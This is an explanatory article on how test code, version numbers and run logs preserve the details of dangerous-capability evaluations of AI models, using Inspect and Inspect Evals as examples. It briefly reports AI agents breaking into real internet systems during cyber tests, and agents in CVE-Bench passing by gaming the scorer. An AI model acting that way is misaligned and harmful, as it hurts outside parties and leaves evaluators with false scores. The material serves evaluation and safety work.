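# Versioned test software and run records as memory for dangerous-capability testing of AI models

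## What a later team needs to know about a past test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The tests discussed here concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AI developers run them before releasing a model and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. People also return to the results later, to judge whether a newer model is more dangerous than the last one or, after an accident, to answer a question that nobody asked at the time of the test. They depend on what the first team left behind: the test software and the version numbers of its parts, the files that the software wrote as it ran, and the published report.

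Tests in biology and chemistry are often sets of written questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Cyber tests give the model something to attack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides secret text (the "flag") on another machine in a network and tells the model to break in and fetch it. A cyber range is a longer exercise of the same kind; one of the UK government's ranges has 32 steps.

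Developers run many of these tests in-house and also buy tests from outside suppliers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists Deloitte, Faculty.ai, Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio among the suppliers of biology tests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests companies' models for offensive hacking and for help with weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

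### From a question to a score

The test below is invented. Its settings copy the baseline from a joint exercise by several government institutes, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

An institute wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network without an expert's help. Its staff cannot attack a real company, so they build 40 capture-the-flag challenges that each represent part of such an attack. In code, the challenges, instructions, tools, limits and scoring together form a task. A task suite is a set of tasks whose results an organisation reports together.

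The harness is the program that runs the task. UK AISI publishes one, Inspect, as open-source software. For each challenge, the harness starts some virtual machines, sends the model its instructions, runs each command the model issues and returns the output. A language model by itself only produces text. Its scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that turns it into an agent. Here the model has one tool for Bash commands and another for Python scripts. It gets ten attempts at each challenge, and an attempt ends when the model submits the flag, gives up or has used 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, is 0.7. A scorer marks each attempt right or wrong, here with a line of code that compares the submitted text with the flag. The harness saves the settings, the scores and a transcript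 of each attempt in a run log. The transcript records the attempt's messages, tool calls and results in order.

Two of the 40 challenges have broken machines, and the engineer in charge drops them. The model succeeds in 133 of the remaining 380 attempts, and the institute reports 35%. If the engineer had counted the broken challenges as failures, the score would have been 33%. If one success in ten attempts counts as solving a challenge, the model has solved 19 of 38, and the score is 50%. A year later a newer model scores 45%. A reader who has only the two reported scores cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the model.

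### The choices behind a score

A later team needs to know exactly which version of a model was tested, because one product name can cover several. Developers save a model at many points in training, and these saved states, called checkpoints, can behave differently. For example, Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges from end to end.

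A later team needs to know which safeguards were active, because a refusal usually counts as a failure and "safeguards off" can mean more than one thing. In the tests that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the company had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally block misuse, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. A team that reads only "without safeguards" could test the wrong version.

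Most of the other choices belong to elicitation, which is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance: prompting, tools, repeated attempts, fine-tuning. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires at least a list of the methods used, because identical models can perform very differently under different elicitation. The size of the difference depends on the test. Seah and colleagues changed one setting at a time for two unnamed models on two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench and Intercode. Rewording the prompt lowered one model's success rate on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%, but across all the data their statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a tool. The models worked around a missing tool, for instance by running Bash commands from inside Python, though on Intercode removing the Python tool multiplied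 token use by 13 for one model and by 120 for the other. Some of those workarounds might well have failed under a tighter token limit, so a setting that hardly matters in one configuration can matter in another.

Temperature affected only one of the two models. The researchers think this is probably because the models differed in two less visible sampling settings, which limit how unlikely a word the model may choose. A later team could not explain the result from a record that gave the temperature but left out those settings.

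A team that reuses an old token limit needs to know whether the earlier model reached it, because a limit that was generous for one model can hold back the next. Both models in the joint exercise stopped improving before one million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who tested mostly newer models on UK AISI's own set of 71 cyber challenges, found all ten still improving at 50 million. The two studies used different challenges, so their results are not directly comparable, but the second also found that newer models make better use of large budgets. The record also needs to include the limit's unit. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of office work, allowed one agent 80 turns, a second 80 iterations and a third 80 model calls, and these counters measure different events.

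Testers also choose how many times a model may try a task and what it learns between tries. One model solved 45 of Intercode's 79 challenges on some attempts and failed them on others, which is why an average success rate can be far below the share of challenges solved at least once. A harness can also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 when the model was told whether each answer was right.

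A test's answer format can completely hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires selecting every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had also used an early variant with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change. Leaving out items also affects comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 items from each of their non-cyber tests and removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and they warn that their absolute scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

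### Where each choice sits

Practice differs between organisations, but a rough division looks like this.

| Choice | Where a later team would usually look | What may exist only in someone's head |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Log (the name the harness called), report (the product name) | Which saved state stood behind the name that day |
| Safeguards | Report | Which filters were off, and whether the model kept its safety training |
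| Prompt and scaffold | Code, log | Which versions the team tried and dropped |
| Tools and network access | Code, log | What each party assumed about the internet connection |
| Time, turn and token limits | Code, log | Why the team chose them; limits on the provider's side |
| Attempts and sampling settings | Log, sometimes the report | Whether the team threw away and repeated any runs |
| Scorer and answer format | Code, with an outline in the report | How the team decided borderline cases |
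| Excluded items | Code or log, as a gap | Why the items are missing |

*EvoCowork* reports limits that had to be recovered from saved run settings during the write-up, so a log can preserve details that nobody noted elsewhere. Reports give less detail than logs. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed system cards (the public reports that developers issue with their models) from spring 2025 and found that none gave full details of elicitation.

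The entries in the last column are all reasons or discarded alternatives. If the engineer in the invented test leaves, the log still shows 38 challenges where the code has 40. Her successor can repair the two machines and run all 40, or leave them out again, but won't know which is right. The engineer may also have tried five prompts and kept the best. If so, a successor who gives the next model one untried prompt compares a tuned score with an untuned one.

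Sometimes nobody involved in a test knows a fact that a later team needs. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines, run by its contractor Irregular, were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding, and neither company knew about it until Anthropic searched the transcripts. Interviewing either team before then would have produced the wrong answer.

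### When people leave

Turnover at the top of evaluation teams is well documented. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team first changed leaders when the company reassigned Aleksander Mądry, and that his successor, Candela, later left the team too. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded it. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it is undisputed that the work was divided and that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to other work after about five months. TNW also reports that Johannes Heidecke, whose job as head of safety systems included the preparedness evaluations, left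 the company the same summer.

CAISI lost two directors within three months in 2026. The second, Chris Fall, had arrived in April, shortly after his predecessor Collin Burns resigned, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) later reported that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have one fewer place to look for the details of a test.

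None of these outlets reported a test that became unrepeatable because someone had left, so this kind of loss is plausible but undocumented. Journalists also report the departures of directors, whereas the person who knows why two challenges are missing is more likely to be an engineer whose departure goes unreported. OpenAI has acknowledged the general problem. It rotates the leadership of its internal safety advisory group every year, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that the terms balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" against fresh perspectives.

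### Four uses of a record

How much a later team needs depends on what it wants to do, and four uses make quite different demands.

Re-running a test means putting a model through it again, either the old model to see whether the result holds or a new one for comparison. This has the most requirements: the version of the task code used at the time, the virtual machines, the scaffold, every setting in the table above, and money for the run. To repeat the old result, the team also needs the old model, which it seldom controls. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a different kind of language-model system, notes that a model running on a company's servers may change while its name stays the same. The study's published files let others check every calculation but leave out the raw prompts and responses, so the study does not claim to be exactly replayable.

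Re-scoring applies a new scorer to saved outputs. It requires the full outputs, the correct answers and the scorer, but no access to the model under test. McFadyen and colleagues first credited a model with the best answer it submitted in an attempt. When they re-scored the attempts using only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most of their tests. Re-scoring works only if the saved outputs contain the information the new scorer needs. SecureBio had to test o1 and o3 again because their answers to single-choice virology questions did not show which other options the models would have selected.

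Re-analysis keeps the scores and changes only the calculation. The invented test's three results, 35%, 33% and 50%, all come from one set of scores. Re-analysis requires a score for each attempt, not just an average, along with details such as the tokens the attempt used. Seah and colleagues used such records to work out how their models would have done under limits from 10,000 tokens upwards, counting an attempt as a success only if it had succeeded within the limit. This method can't show how a model would have done with a higher limit than it had in the test, because the record of an attempt that stopped at 2.5 million tokens doesn't show what the model would have done with another million. It also assumes that a model with a lower limit would have worked in the same way, which may not be true if the model knows its limit.

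A later team can re-read transcripts to find out what happened during an attempt. Seah and colleagues looked for broken machines, malformed tool calls and models that gave up. Anthropic searched 141,006 old runs for cases where a model had reached the internet, and found six in which the model had then broken into real systems. Such a search requires complete transcripts, including tool results as well as the model's own words, and permission to read them, which outsiders rarely have. It may also require help from staff. Anthropic has since engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents, and their agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's employees as well as the transcripts.

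## How Inspect turns an evaluation into code

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its Python harness, in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. The institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect.

More than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by mid-2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. It lists two independent evaluation organisations as users. Apollo Research builds all its new tests on Inspect, and METR has built its own cloud platform on top of it. Other government institutions, which the institute does not name, have also adopted it. The list includes no company that develops frontier models, so it isn't evidence that developers run their own pre-release tests on Inspect. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* recorded about 3.7 million downloads in 30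 days in May 2026, but this doesn't settle the question because the count includes automated systems, which may install the same package many times a day.

### A hidden string on a test machine

In Inspect, a task is a Python function that combines a dataset, a solver, a scorer and optional settings. The pseudocode below simplifies the capture-the-flag example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide. The machine and its flag are fictional.

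```
task find_string:
    dataset:
        sample 1:
            input:   "A text file on this machine contains a string
                      of the form FLAG{...}. Find it and submit it."
            target:  "FLAG{blue-kettle}"
            files:   copy notes.txt to /home/guest/old/notes.txt
    solver:          react agent
                         prompt: "Explore the system with your tools."
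                         tools:  bash
                         submissions allowed: 1
    sandbox:         Docker container, no network
    message limit:   30
    scorer:          includes (is the target in the submitted answer?)
    metric:          accuracy
    repeats:         10

run find_string with model = "provider/model-name"
```

The dataset holds the task's items, which Inspect calls samples. Each sample pairs an input for the model with a target for the scorer. Inspect starts a Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small separate computer, and copies the sample's file into it. Inspect then passes the solver a task state, a running record of the attempt that at first contains little more than the input.

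The solver takes the task state, gets an answer and returns the updated state. For a multiple-choice question, that can be a single call to the model. The react agent in this task is a scaffold that repeatedly sends the model the conversation and a description of each tool, runs the command in the model's reply, and adds the output to the conversation. The model might list the files in the home folder, search them for "FLAG{" and submit the string it finds.

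A tool takes arguments from the model and returns a result, usually text. The Bash tool runs commands in the sandbox, here the container, so a destructive command doesn't touch the tester's files. Inspect ends the attempt if it reaches 30 messages. A task can also limit tokens, cost, total time, and working time, which excludes time spent waiting.

Each call to the model goes through a component called a model provider. It converts the conversation, the tool descriptions and settings such as temperature into the format that one company's servers accept, and returns the reply in Inspect's format. Inspect supports more than 20 providers. It can also run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on the tester's hardware.

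After the agent submits an answer, the scorer takes the final task state and the target and returns a score. The "includes" scorer accepts any answer that contains the target, so a model that submits a list of guesses passes if any of them is right. The metric combines the scores from all the attempts into the figure that a team reports. If the model finds the string in seven of the ten repeats, the accuracy is 70%.

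### What a successor gains

A successor who opens this file can read the prompt, the tools and the limit, and run the test. If she had only a written description, she would have to rebuild the software and guess at whatever the description omits. To test a newer model, she changes the model's name in one command without editing the task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, she can replace the other components in a similar way, except the dataset, scorer and metrics, which require a few lines of code. Another command applies a new scorer to an old run log.

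The drawback of this flexibility is that a past run may not have used the defaults in the task file. Settings on the command line override those in the task, and so do settings in a ".env" file, a small text file that Inspect looks for in the current folder and then in the folders above it. An engineer could set the temperature to 0 in a ".env" file, and the task file would not show it. If the run log survives, a successor can export the settings that the run used and feed them back into Inspect.

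Changing the model under test can also change the grader by accident. A language model often grades free-text answers, and by default Inspect's built-in scorers use the model under test for this. If a successor changes only the model's name, each model will have graded its own answers, and part of the difference in scores may come from the grading. Naming a fixed grader avoids this.

New staff may already know Inspect from research or an earlier job. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research speculates that a common framework helps teams share expertise, but gives no measurement. It reports from experience that moving its tests into its partners' frameworks was "quite painful". It also expected that switching to Inspect would require weeks of work on existing tests, introduce new bugs and reduce its control over design decisions.

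### The Inspect Evals collection

A successor may not have to write the task, because it may already be in Inspect Evals, a public collection that the UK AI Security Institute started in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). It has more than 120 evaluations, with over 200 tasks in total. The UK institute notes that tests of agents used to take a long time to set up, and that a single command now runs the ones in the collection. Frontier AI labs and other countries' safety institutes were among the early contributors.

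The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* list includes these tests of dangerous capabilities, or of knowledge close to them:

| Test | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| GDM Dangerous Capabilities | Break into machines and find flags | 13 |
| Cybench | Solve challenges from professional-level hacking competitions | 39 |
| 3CB | Carry out offensive cyber tasks | 13 |
| CVEBench | Exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications | 40 |
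| CyberGym | Analyse real software vulnerabilities | 6,028 |
| WMDP | Answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge | 3,668 |
| LAB-Bench | Answer questions about biology research | 199 in its literature subset |

The first test in the table comes from a developer, Google DeepMind, which ran each of the 13 challenges ten times and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. The public version also makes ten attempts, but Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* describes its score as a simple accuracy. A team comparing its result with Google DeepMind's therefore has to check that both use the same scoring rule. The collection also includes cyber tests from Meta. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* explains that the public version leaves out two prototypes, on autonomous uplift and automatic patching, until they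 have "more grounded implementations".

A copy in the collection can have fewer items than the original. Cybench has 40 challenges, but the collection's maintainers removed one from their copy in March 2026 because of its licence. The collection's copy of InterCode has 78 items, one fewer than the government institutes used in their joint exercise.

Since 8 May 2026 the collection has accepted no new task code. Authors keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives the reasons, including one that affects re-runs. A test stays stable if its author pins its dependencies, which means specifying the exact version of each piece of outside software, but in a single package with 120 evaluations, one test's pins conflict with another's. Users now install each new test separately, and authors must pin any outside assets.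 However, a new test may vanish if its author deletes the repository and nobody else has a copy.

### What the code leaves unfixed

Even if a task file has not changed for years, re-running it can fail or produce a different score, because much of what the task needs is stored elsewhere.

One weak point is that the model behind a name can change. An earlier edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide used an example whose model name ended in "latest". A dated name is easy to use, but it works only while the company still offers that model, and even then another model may answer some requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that Inspect now prices each request at the rates of the model that served it, which can differ from the model the tester named, for example when a fallback model answers after a refusal. Models may often refuse requests in a test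 about weapons, so such fallbacks could mix two models' answers in one score. A team that must have the identical model in five years can choose one with open weights and save the files, but it then has to pay for the hardware. It can't do this if the developer keeps the weights private.

Companies also retire models that serve as graders. If the task's author has given the grader a named role, a successor can assign another model to that role from the command line. Otherwise, she may have to edit the task. A new grader may be stricter than the old one, so she should also use it to re-score the older model's answers. Re-scoring takes at least one more model call per saved answer. The team can keep using an open-weight grader once it has a copy, but such a grader may judge technical answers less well.

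The GDM challenges depend on container images, the saved files Docker uses to start a machine. Inspect downloads these from a remote registry. The maintainers removed the flags from the public code to keep them away from web crawlers, so the real flags exist only inside the images. If the images disappear, a successor can rebuild the machines from the published build files but would have to invent new flags. The build might also install newer packages that no longer have the weakness the model is supposed to exploit. CVEBench needs a package that the installer fetches from a code repository, as Inspect Evals' *CVEBench* notes. The Python version also matters, because SciKnowEval, a science test in the collection, needs a package that the collection installs only on Python 3.12 or older.

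The remedy is to copy images, packages and datasets while they are still available. Inspect Evals partly supports this. A team can download datasets and other large assets on a connected machine and move them to one without network access, as long as both machines run the same version of the collection. The maintainers recommend 100 GB of free disk space for running the evaluations, so storage is a minor expense. A more serious drawback is that frozen software gets no security fixes.

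A team can check with little effort whether old machines still work. Some Cybench challenges come with a known solution, and Inspect Evals' *Cybench* gives a command that runs these solutions to check that the challenges are solvable. In the previous section's invented test, a check like this would have shown the successor whether the two excluded machines were still broken.

Saved images don't help much if the model can reach the live internet. BrowseComp, a test of web research with 1,266 questions, depends on pages that may change or vanish, and somebody may publish the answers. Cybench can also have internet access, and its documentation is inconsistent about the default sandbox. A warning gives it as Kubernetes, which can restrict the model to chosen domains, while the parameter list gives Docker, which has unrestricted access. Someone who relied on the warning could believe that an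 old run was restricted when it wasn't. Blocking the network makes a test easier to repeat, but it also stops the agent from downloading tools, which may lower its score. Allowing a few domains is a compromise, although the content of those sites can still change. A team could save the web pages for a test that uses a known set, but for open-ended browsing nobody knows beforehand which pages an agent will visit.

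Inspect changes quickly. The institute published 11 releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. One changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with the warning that "baselines may shift on rerun". Another corrected two scorers that had given full marks whenever the target became empty after text clean-up. Others changed how Inspect counts working time, so the same limit may stop an agent earlier or later than before.

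A change in the framework can also force a change in a task. In April 2026 the maintainers of the GDM challenges replaced an agent that Inspect had deprecated. When a model stalls, the new agent reminds it to submit an answer, and Inspect Evals warns that this may lead models to submit earlier. Until the maintainers fixed it on 1 May, the new code also mistakenly used the message limit as the limit on submissions, so a run with default settings allowed up to 50 guesses at a flag. The maintainers gave the task one new version number for the replacement and another for the fix.

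A team can pin Inspect to an old release, but support for new models comes in newer releases. In October alone, the institute added support for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra. It also fixed an error that stopped some agent runs when Inspect did not recognise a Claude model. Companies also change their interfaces, and requests to the search company Perplexity failed until an update adapted Inspect to its new one. Newer tests may need a newer framework as well. Version 0.30.0 of the collection, for example, requires an Inspect release from late October 2026 or later. A team comparing this year's model with last year's may therefore find that no old release runs both. If the provider still offers the older model, the team can run it again on the current release, but this requires a second full set of runs.

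## How version numbers show whether two scores can be compared

Somebody may correct a task's scorer, replace some of its questions or change a time limit between two runs. A team that doesn't know this may credit the newer model with a gain that came from the change to the task. Since February 2026, every task in Inspect Evals has had a version number that indicates such changes.

### A number and a letter

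A task's version has the form N-X, for example 3-A. N is the comparability version, a whole number that increases when a change could make a model's old and new scores incomparable. X is a letter that advances when the way of calling the task changes. A new task starts at 1-A. The number and the letter change independently and never go back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives examples of changes that raise N:

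- bug fixes that affect results
- changes to the scoring logic
- changes to the dataset
- changes to parameters that influence the model's behaviour or the scoring
- changes to the prompt

The letter advances if old commands stop working on the new version or new commands fail on the old one. For example, if the maintainers rename a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens", commands with the old name fail. If they add an option to shuffle the questions, commands that use it fail on earlier versions. Users may have to rewrite commands after such a change, but the old scores remain valid.

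Every new version needs an entry in the task's changelog, a dated list of what changed. Some evaluations consist of several tasks that share a changelog and whose versions rise together, so a task's N can go up because another task in the evaluation changed.

The task version is easy to confuse with three other identifiers:

| Identifier | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | 4-B | The state of one task, as far as comparison and use are concerned |
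| Package version | 0.30.0 | A release of the whole Inspect Evals collection |
| Commit | 3cbce9e | The exact state of all the code in the repository at one moment |
| Inspect version | 0.3.285 | A release of the harness that runs the task |

The package version doesn't reliably show whether two scores can be compared. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, its last number rises for bug fixes, which include corrections to scorers and datasets. A release that raises only this number can therefore make a task's old scores useless for comparison, while a larger version change may only add new tests. A commit identifies the code exactly, but it doesn't show whether scores from two commits are comparable.

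Inspect records the versions of the task, the collection and Inspect itself in the run log. The log's "task_version" field holds only N, and the full task version is in the metadata.

### A better model or a longer time limit?

The maintainers use MLE-Bench as an example to explain the scheme. In this test, agents build machine-learning models for past competitions on the data-science website Kaggle. MLE-Bench doesn't test hacking or weapons knowledge, but the same reasoning applies to tests that do.

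In Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a team runs GPT-4o on a short list of competitions at version 3-A, and it produces a valid submission 90.9% of the time. The team then upgrades the package and runs GPT-5, which scores 95.5%. However, the upgrade also moved the task to version 4-B, which raised the time limit per sample to six minutes, according to the changelog. A model with more time may produce better submissions, so the gain could come partly or wholly from the longer limit.

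There may also be no gain to explain. The guide gives standard errors of 0.061 for GPT-4o and 0.044 for GPT-5, which indicate how far each score might vary by chance. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how the collection's maintainers compare two models. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

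√(0.061² + 0.044²) ≈ 0.075

The scores differ by 0.046, well under one standard error. The 95% confidence interval is 0.046 ± 1.96 × 0.075, or roughly −0.10 to 0.19, so the result is compatible with GPT-5 being worse than GPT-4o.

A paired comparison is usually more precise because it removes variation in difficulty between competitions. To calculate its standard error, the team subtracts one model's score from the other's on each competition, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of competitions. The example's scores correspond to 20 successes out of 22 for GPT-4o and 21 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 succeeded on every competition that GPT-4o did, plus one more, the paired standard error would be about 0.045. If the two models failed on entirely different competitions, it would be about 0.080. The interval includes zero in both cases. With independent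 scores at the same success rates, the team would need about 230 competitions to detect a difference this small, and the full suite now has 73.

The guide calls its numbers illustrative, so they are not evidence about either model. The changelog for Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench* supports this caution because, by version 3-A, only 20 of the 22 competitions on the short list could still run.

A rise in N also doesn't prove that scores have changed. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* reports GPT-4o's scores on both versions and attributes the lower scores on 3-A to its shorter time limit. The share of submissions that beat the median was 0.455 on 3-A and 0.591 on 4-B, but this difference of 0.136 has a standard error of about 0.15. The share of valid submissions was the same on both versions. The longer limit may well have helped, but these runs are too small to show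 it, and the guide says that differences within the standard error are probably noise.

### Backfilling and freezing

If N differs between two runs, a team can run the older model on the current version of the task (backfilling) or the newer model on the old version (freezing). The MLE-Bench example includes illustrative scores for both:

| | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.920 |
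| GPT-5 | 0.940 | 0.955 |

The original comparison set GPT-4o at 3-A against GPT-5 at 4-B. Backfilling adds GPT-4o's score at 4-B, which is 0.920, and the gap between the models there is 0.035. Freezing adds GPT-5's score at 3-A, which is 0.940, and the gap there is 0.031. The two gaps may differ more on a real test, because a longer limit helps only a model that would otherwise have run out of time, so it can widen or narrow the gap.

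To backfill, a team installs the current version, runs every older model it wants to compare, and checks in the logs that all the results share the same N. The older models must still be available.

The number of reruns grows with the number of older models and with each rise in N. MLE-Bench went from N = 2 to N = 7 between 16 February and 21 April 2026. A team that kept four older models up to date would have needed 20 extra runs, although it could have avoided most of them by waiting until it had a new model to compare. Runs can also be long and need a lot of storage. A full run of CyberGym, a test on real software vulnerabilities, took GPT-4.1 about 11 hours, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, and the dataset takes up 236 GB.

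Freezing takes more searching but fewer runs. Suppose a team wants MLE-Bench 3-A and no release of the package contains it. The team finds the next version, 4-B, in the changelog and searches the code history for the commit that introduced 4-B. It installs the commit just before that one, prints the task's version to confirm that it is 3-A, and runs the new model. The older model's score still counts, so the team doesn't have to run that model again. Freezing is therefore the only one of the two options that works when a company has retired the older model.

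However, an old version of the collection still has its old bugs, and installing it may not reproduce the original test software. Version 0.30.0, for example, accepts any Inspect release from 0.3.285 onwards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's package page. Someone who installs it years later will normally get a much newer Inspect unless they also pin Inspect to the version in the old log, and that version may not support the new model.

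Outside code causes a similar problem. Until version 5-B, in March 2026, the file that builds the MLE-Bench container did not specify which version of the original benchmark's code to copy. Anyone who rebuilds 4-B today may therefore get different code from a team that built it in February. New users cannot recreate some old versions. Two Kaggle competitions were dropped in February because users could no longer accept their rules on the website.

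Some changes require no new model runs. When the maintainers removed one Cybench challenge, a team with a score for each challenge could drop it from its old result and recalculate. If only the scorer has changed, the team can apply the new scorer to saved outputs. The guide doesn't mention either method, but both take less compute than backfilling and also work for a retired model.

### What the version number can miss

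N depends on the judgement of the person proposing a change, who decides whether it could affect results, though a reviewer can disagree. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives the rule of thumb that any change which could affect results or the interface needs a new version. A language model does a first review of each proposal. Contributors also test their changes, but the guide suggests trying a few samples, such as ten. Ten samples may reveal a crash, but they can't reliably detect a shift of a few percentage points. In practice, people decide mostly by reading the code rather than by measuring whether scores moved.

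The maintainers have sometimes been strict about raising N. They raised it for Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* when the task received the same new agent as the GDM challenges, although that agent's reminder to submit is only one sentence long.

Other cases are harder to classify. On 9 April 2026 the maintainers fixed a fault in MLE-Bench that let simultaneous runs overwrite each other's hardware settings. An affected agent could have had fewer processors than the tester intended, which might have lowered its score. The fix came with a new option for users, and the maintainers changed only the letter in the version number. This is defensible because the fault could affect only teams that ran several configurations at once, but those teams would not learn from N that their old scores were suspect.

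N can also rise when the test has not changed. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval_2* went from version 2.0.0 to 3-A on 16 February 2026, and the only reason listed in its changelog is the switch to the new numbering. The maintainers had changed the test itself three weeks earlier, when they removed duplicate records. A team that sees two different values of N should therefore read the changelog before paying for new runs.

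Scores with the same N also need checking before they are compared. The guide to running old versions goes too far in stating that two logs with the same task version have comparable results. At version 2-A of CyberGym, GPT-4.1 scored 0.700 in an early report by Inspect Evals and 0.116 in a later one. Comparing these two scores would be meaningless, because the early run used ten samples, five of which the test's creators had described as easy, while the later run used all 1,507 vulnerabilities.

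A command-line setting can change what a score measures. By default, 3CB repeats each challenge ten times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a user asks for five repeats and changes nothing else, Inspect reports the average success rate. Both runs carry the same N, but the second score will usually be lower because the calculation has changed. Corrections to Inspect itself, such as the October 2026 fix to two overly generous scorers, don't raise a task's N either.

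Data from outside the collection can change without any edit to the task. A task might download its questions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai.dataset* reference, Inspect reads the dataset once and then reuses the saved copy unless the task specifies a revision. If the dataset's owner corrects some questions in March, a colleague who downloaded it in January keeps the old ones, while a new colleague gets the corrected ones, and their logs can still show the same task version. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends pinning each dataset to a commit so that later changes by the owner don't affect the task. Pinning doesn't help if the owner deletes the data.

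The N-X scheme may cover a shrinking share of tests. Test authors now keep the code for new tests in their own repositories, and the four requirements that Inspect Evals lists for such a repository do not include an N-X version. But an automated check requires the listing to point to a specific commit. A later team can therefore retrieve the exact code, but may have to work out for itself whether two commits give comparable scores.

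Private test suites are the hardest for outsiders to compare across versions. Developers and their contractors keep many biology and chemistry questions secret, partly so that models don't learn the answers in training. An organisation can number its private versions carefully and still publish no changelog. A reader who sees the same test name in two system cards then can't check whether the questions changed, as they did between variants of the Virology Capabilities Test. Even the collection's maintainers have trouble with private tests, because Abbas and colleagues report no standard way to access them without risking a leak. An organisation could publish a changelog for a private suite that gives the date of each change, the number of items affected and the reason, without revealing any questions. METR, for instance, gave its revised task suite a new version number.

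### Correcting a test or continuing a series

A long series of scores is useful because it shows how fast a dangerous capability is growing. Any correction to the test could interrupt the series, so a team may be tempted to leave a known fault unfixed.

In CyberGym, an agent receives a description of a known vulnerability and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers it. The scorer tries the input on the vulnerable program and on a repaired one. On 3 April 2026 the maintainers released version 2-A, which fixed a bug that had made the test check the wrong proof of concept. The changelog states that results from previous versions are invalid, so continuing on the old version would have produced consistent but wrong scores. The maintainers ran GPT-4.1 on the full set in May, which gives the corrected series a starting point. A team that tested a now-retired model before April has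 lost its score unless it saved the submitted inputs and can run them through the corrected scorer.

The decision is harder when an old test is roughly right but too generous. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two shortcuts they found in their own test of attacks on web applications. In three tasks, an agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the scorer only checked whether something had contacted it. Agents based on GPT-4o contacted the server themselves. In nine other tasks, the scorer looked for a particular command in the database's records, and an agent could pass by placing the command where the database would never run it. The corrected tasks accept traffic to the server only from the web application and require agents to extract data from the database. The first fix lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and the second by up to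 32.5%.

If an institute tested last year's model on the old version and this year's on the corrected one, the newer model could look less dangerous because the marking was stricter. Using the old version for both would avoid this mistake, but models could still use its shortcuts. That would be harmless if every model gained equally from them, which is unlikely. An older model might pass mainly through shortcuts while a newer one carries out the full attack. The old scorer would give both the same mark, so the institute would miss the change it wanted to detect.

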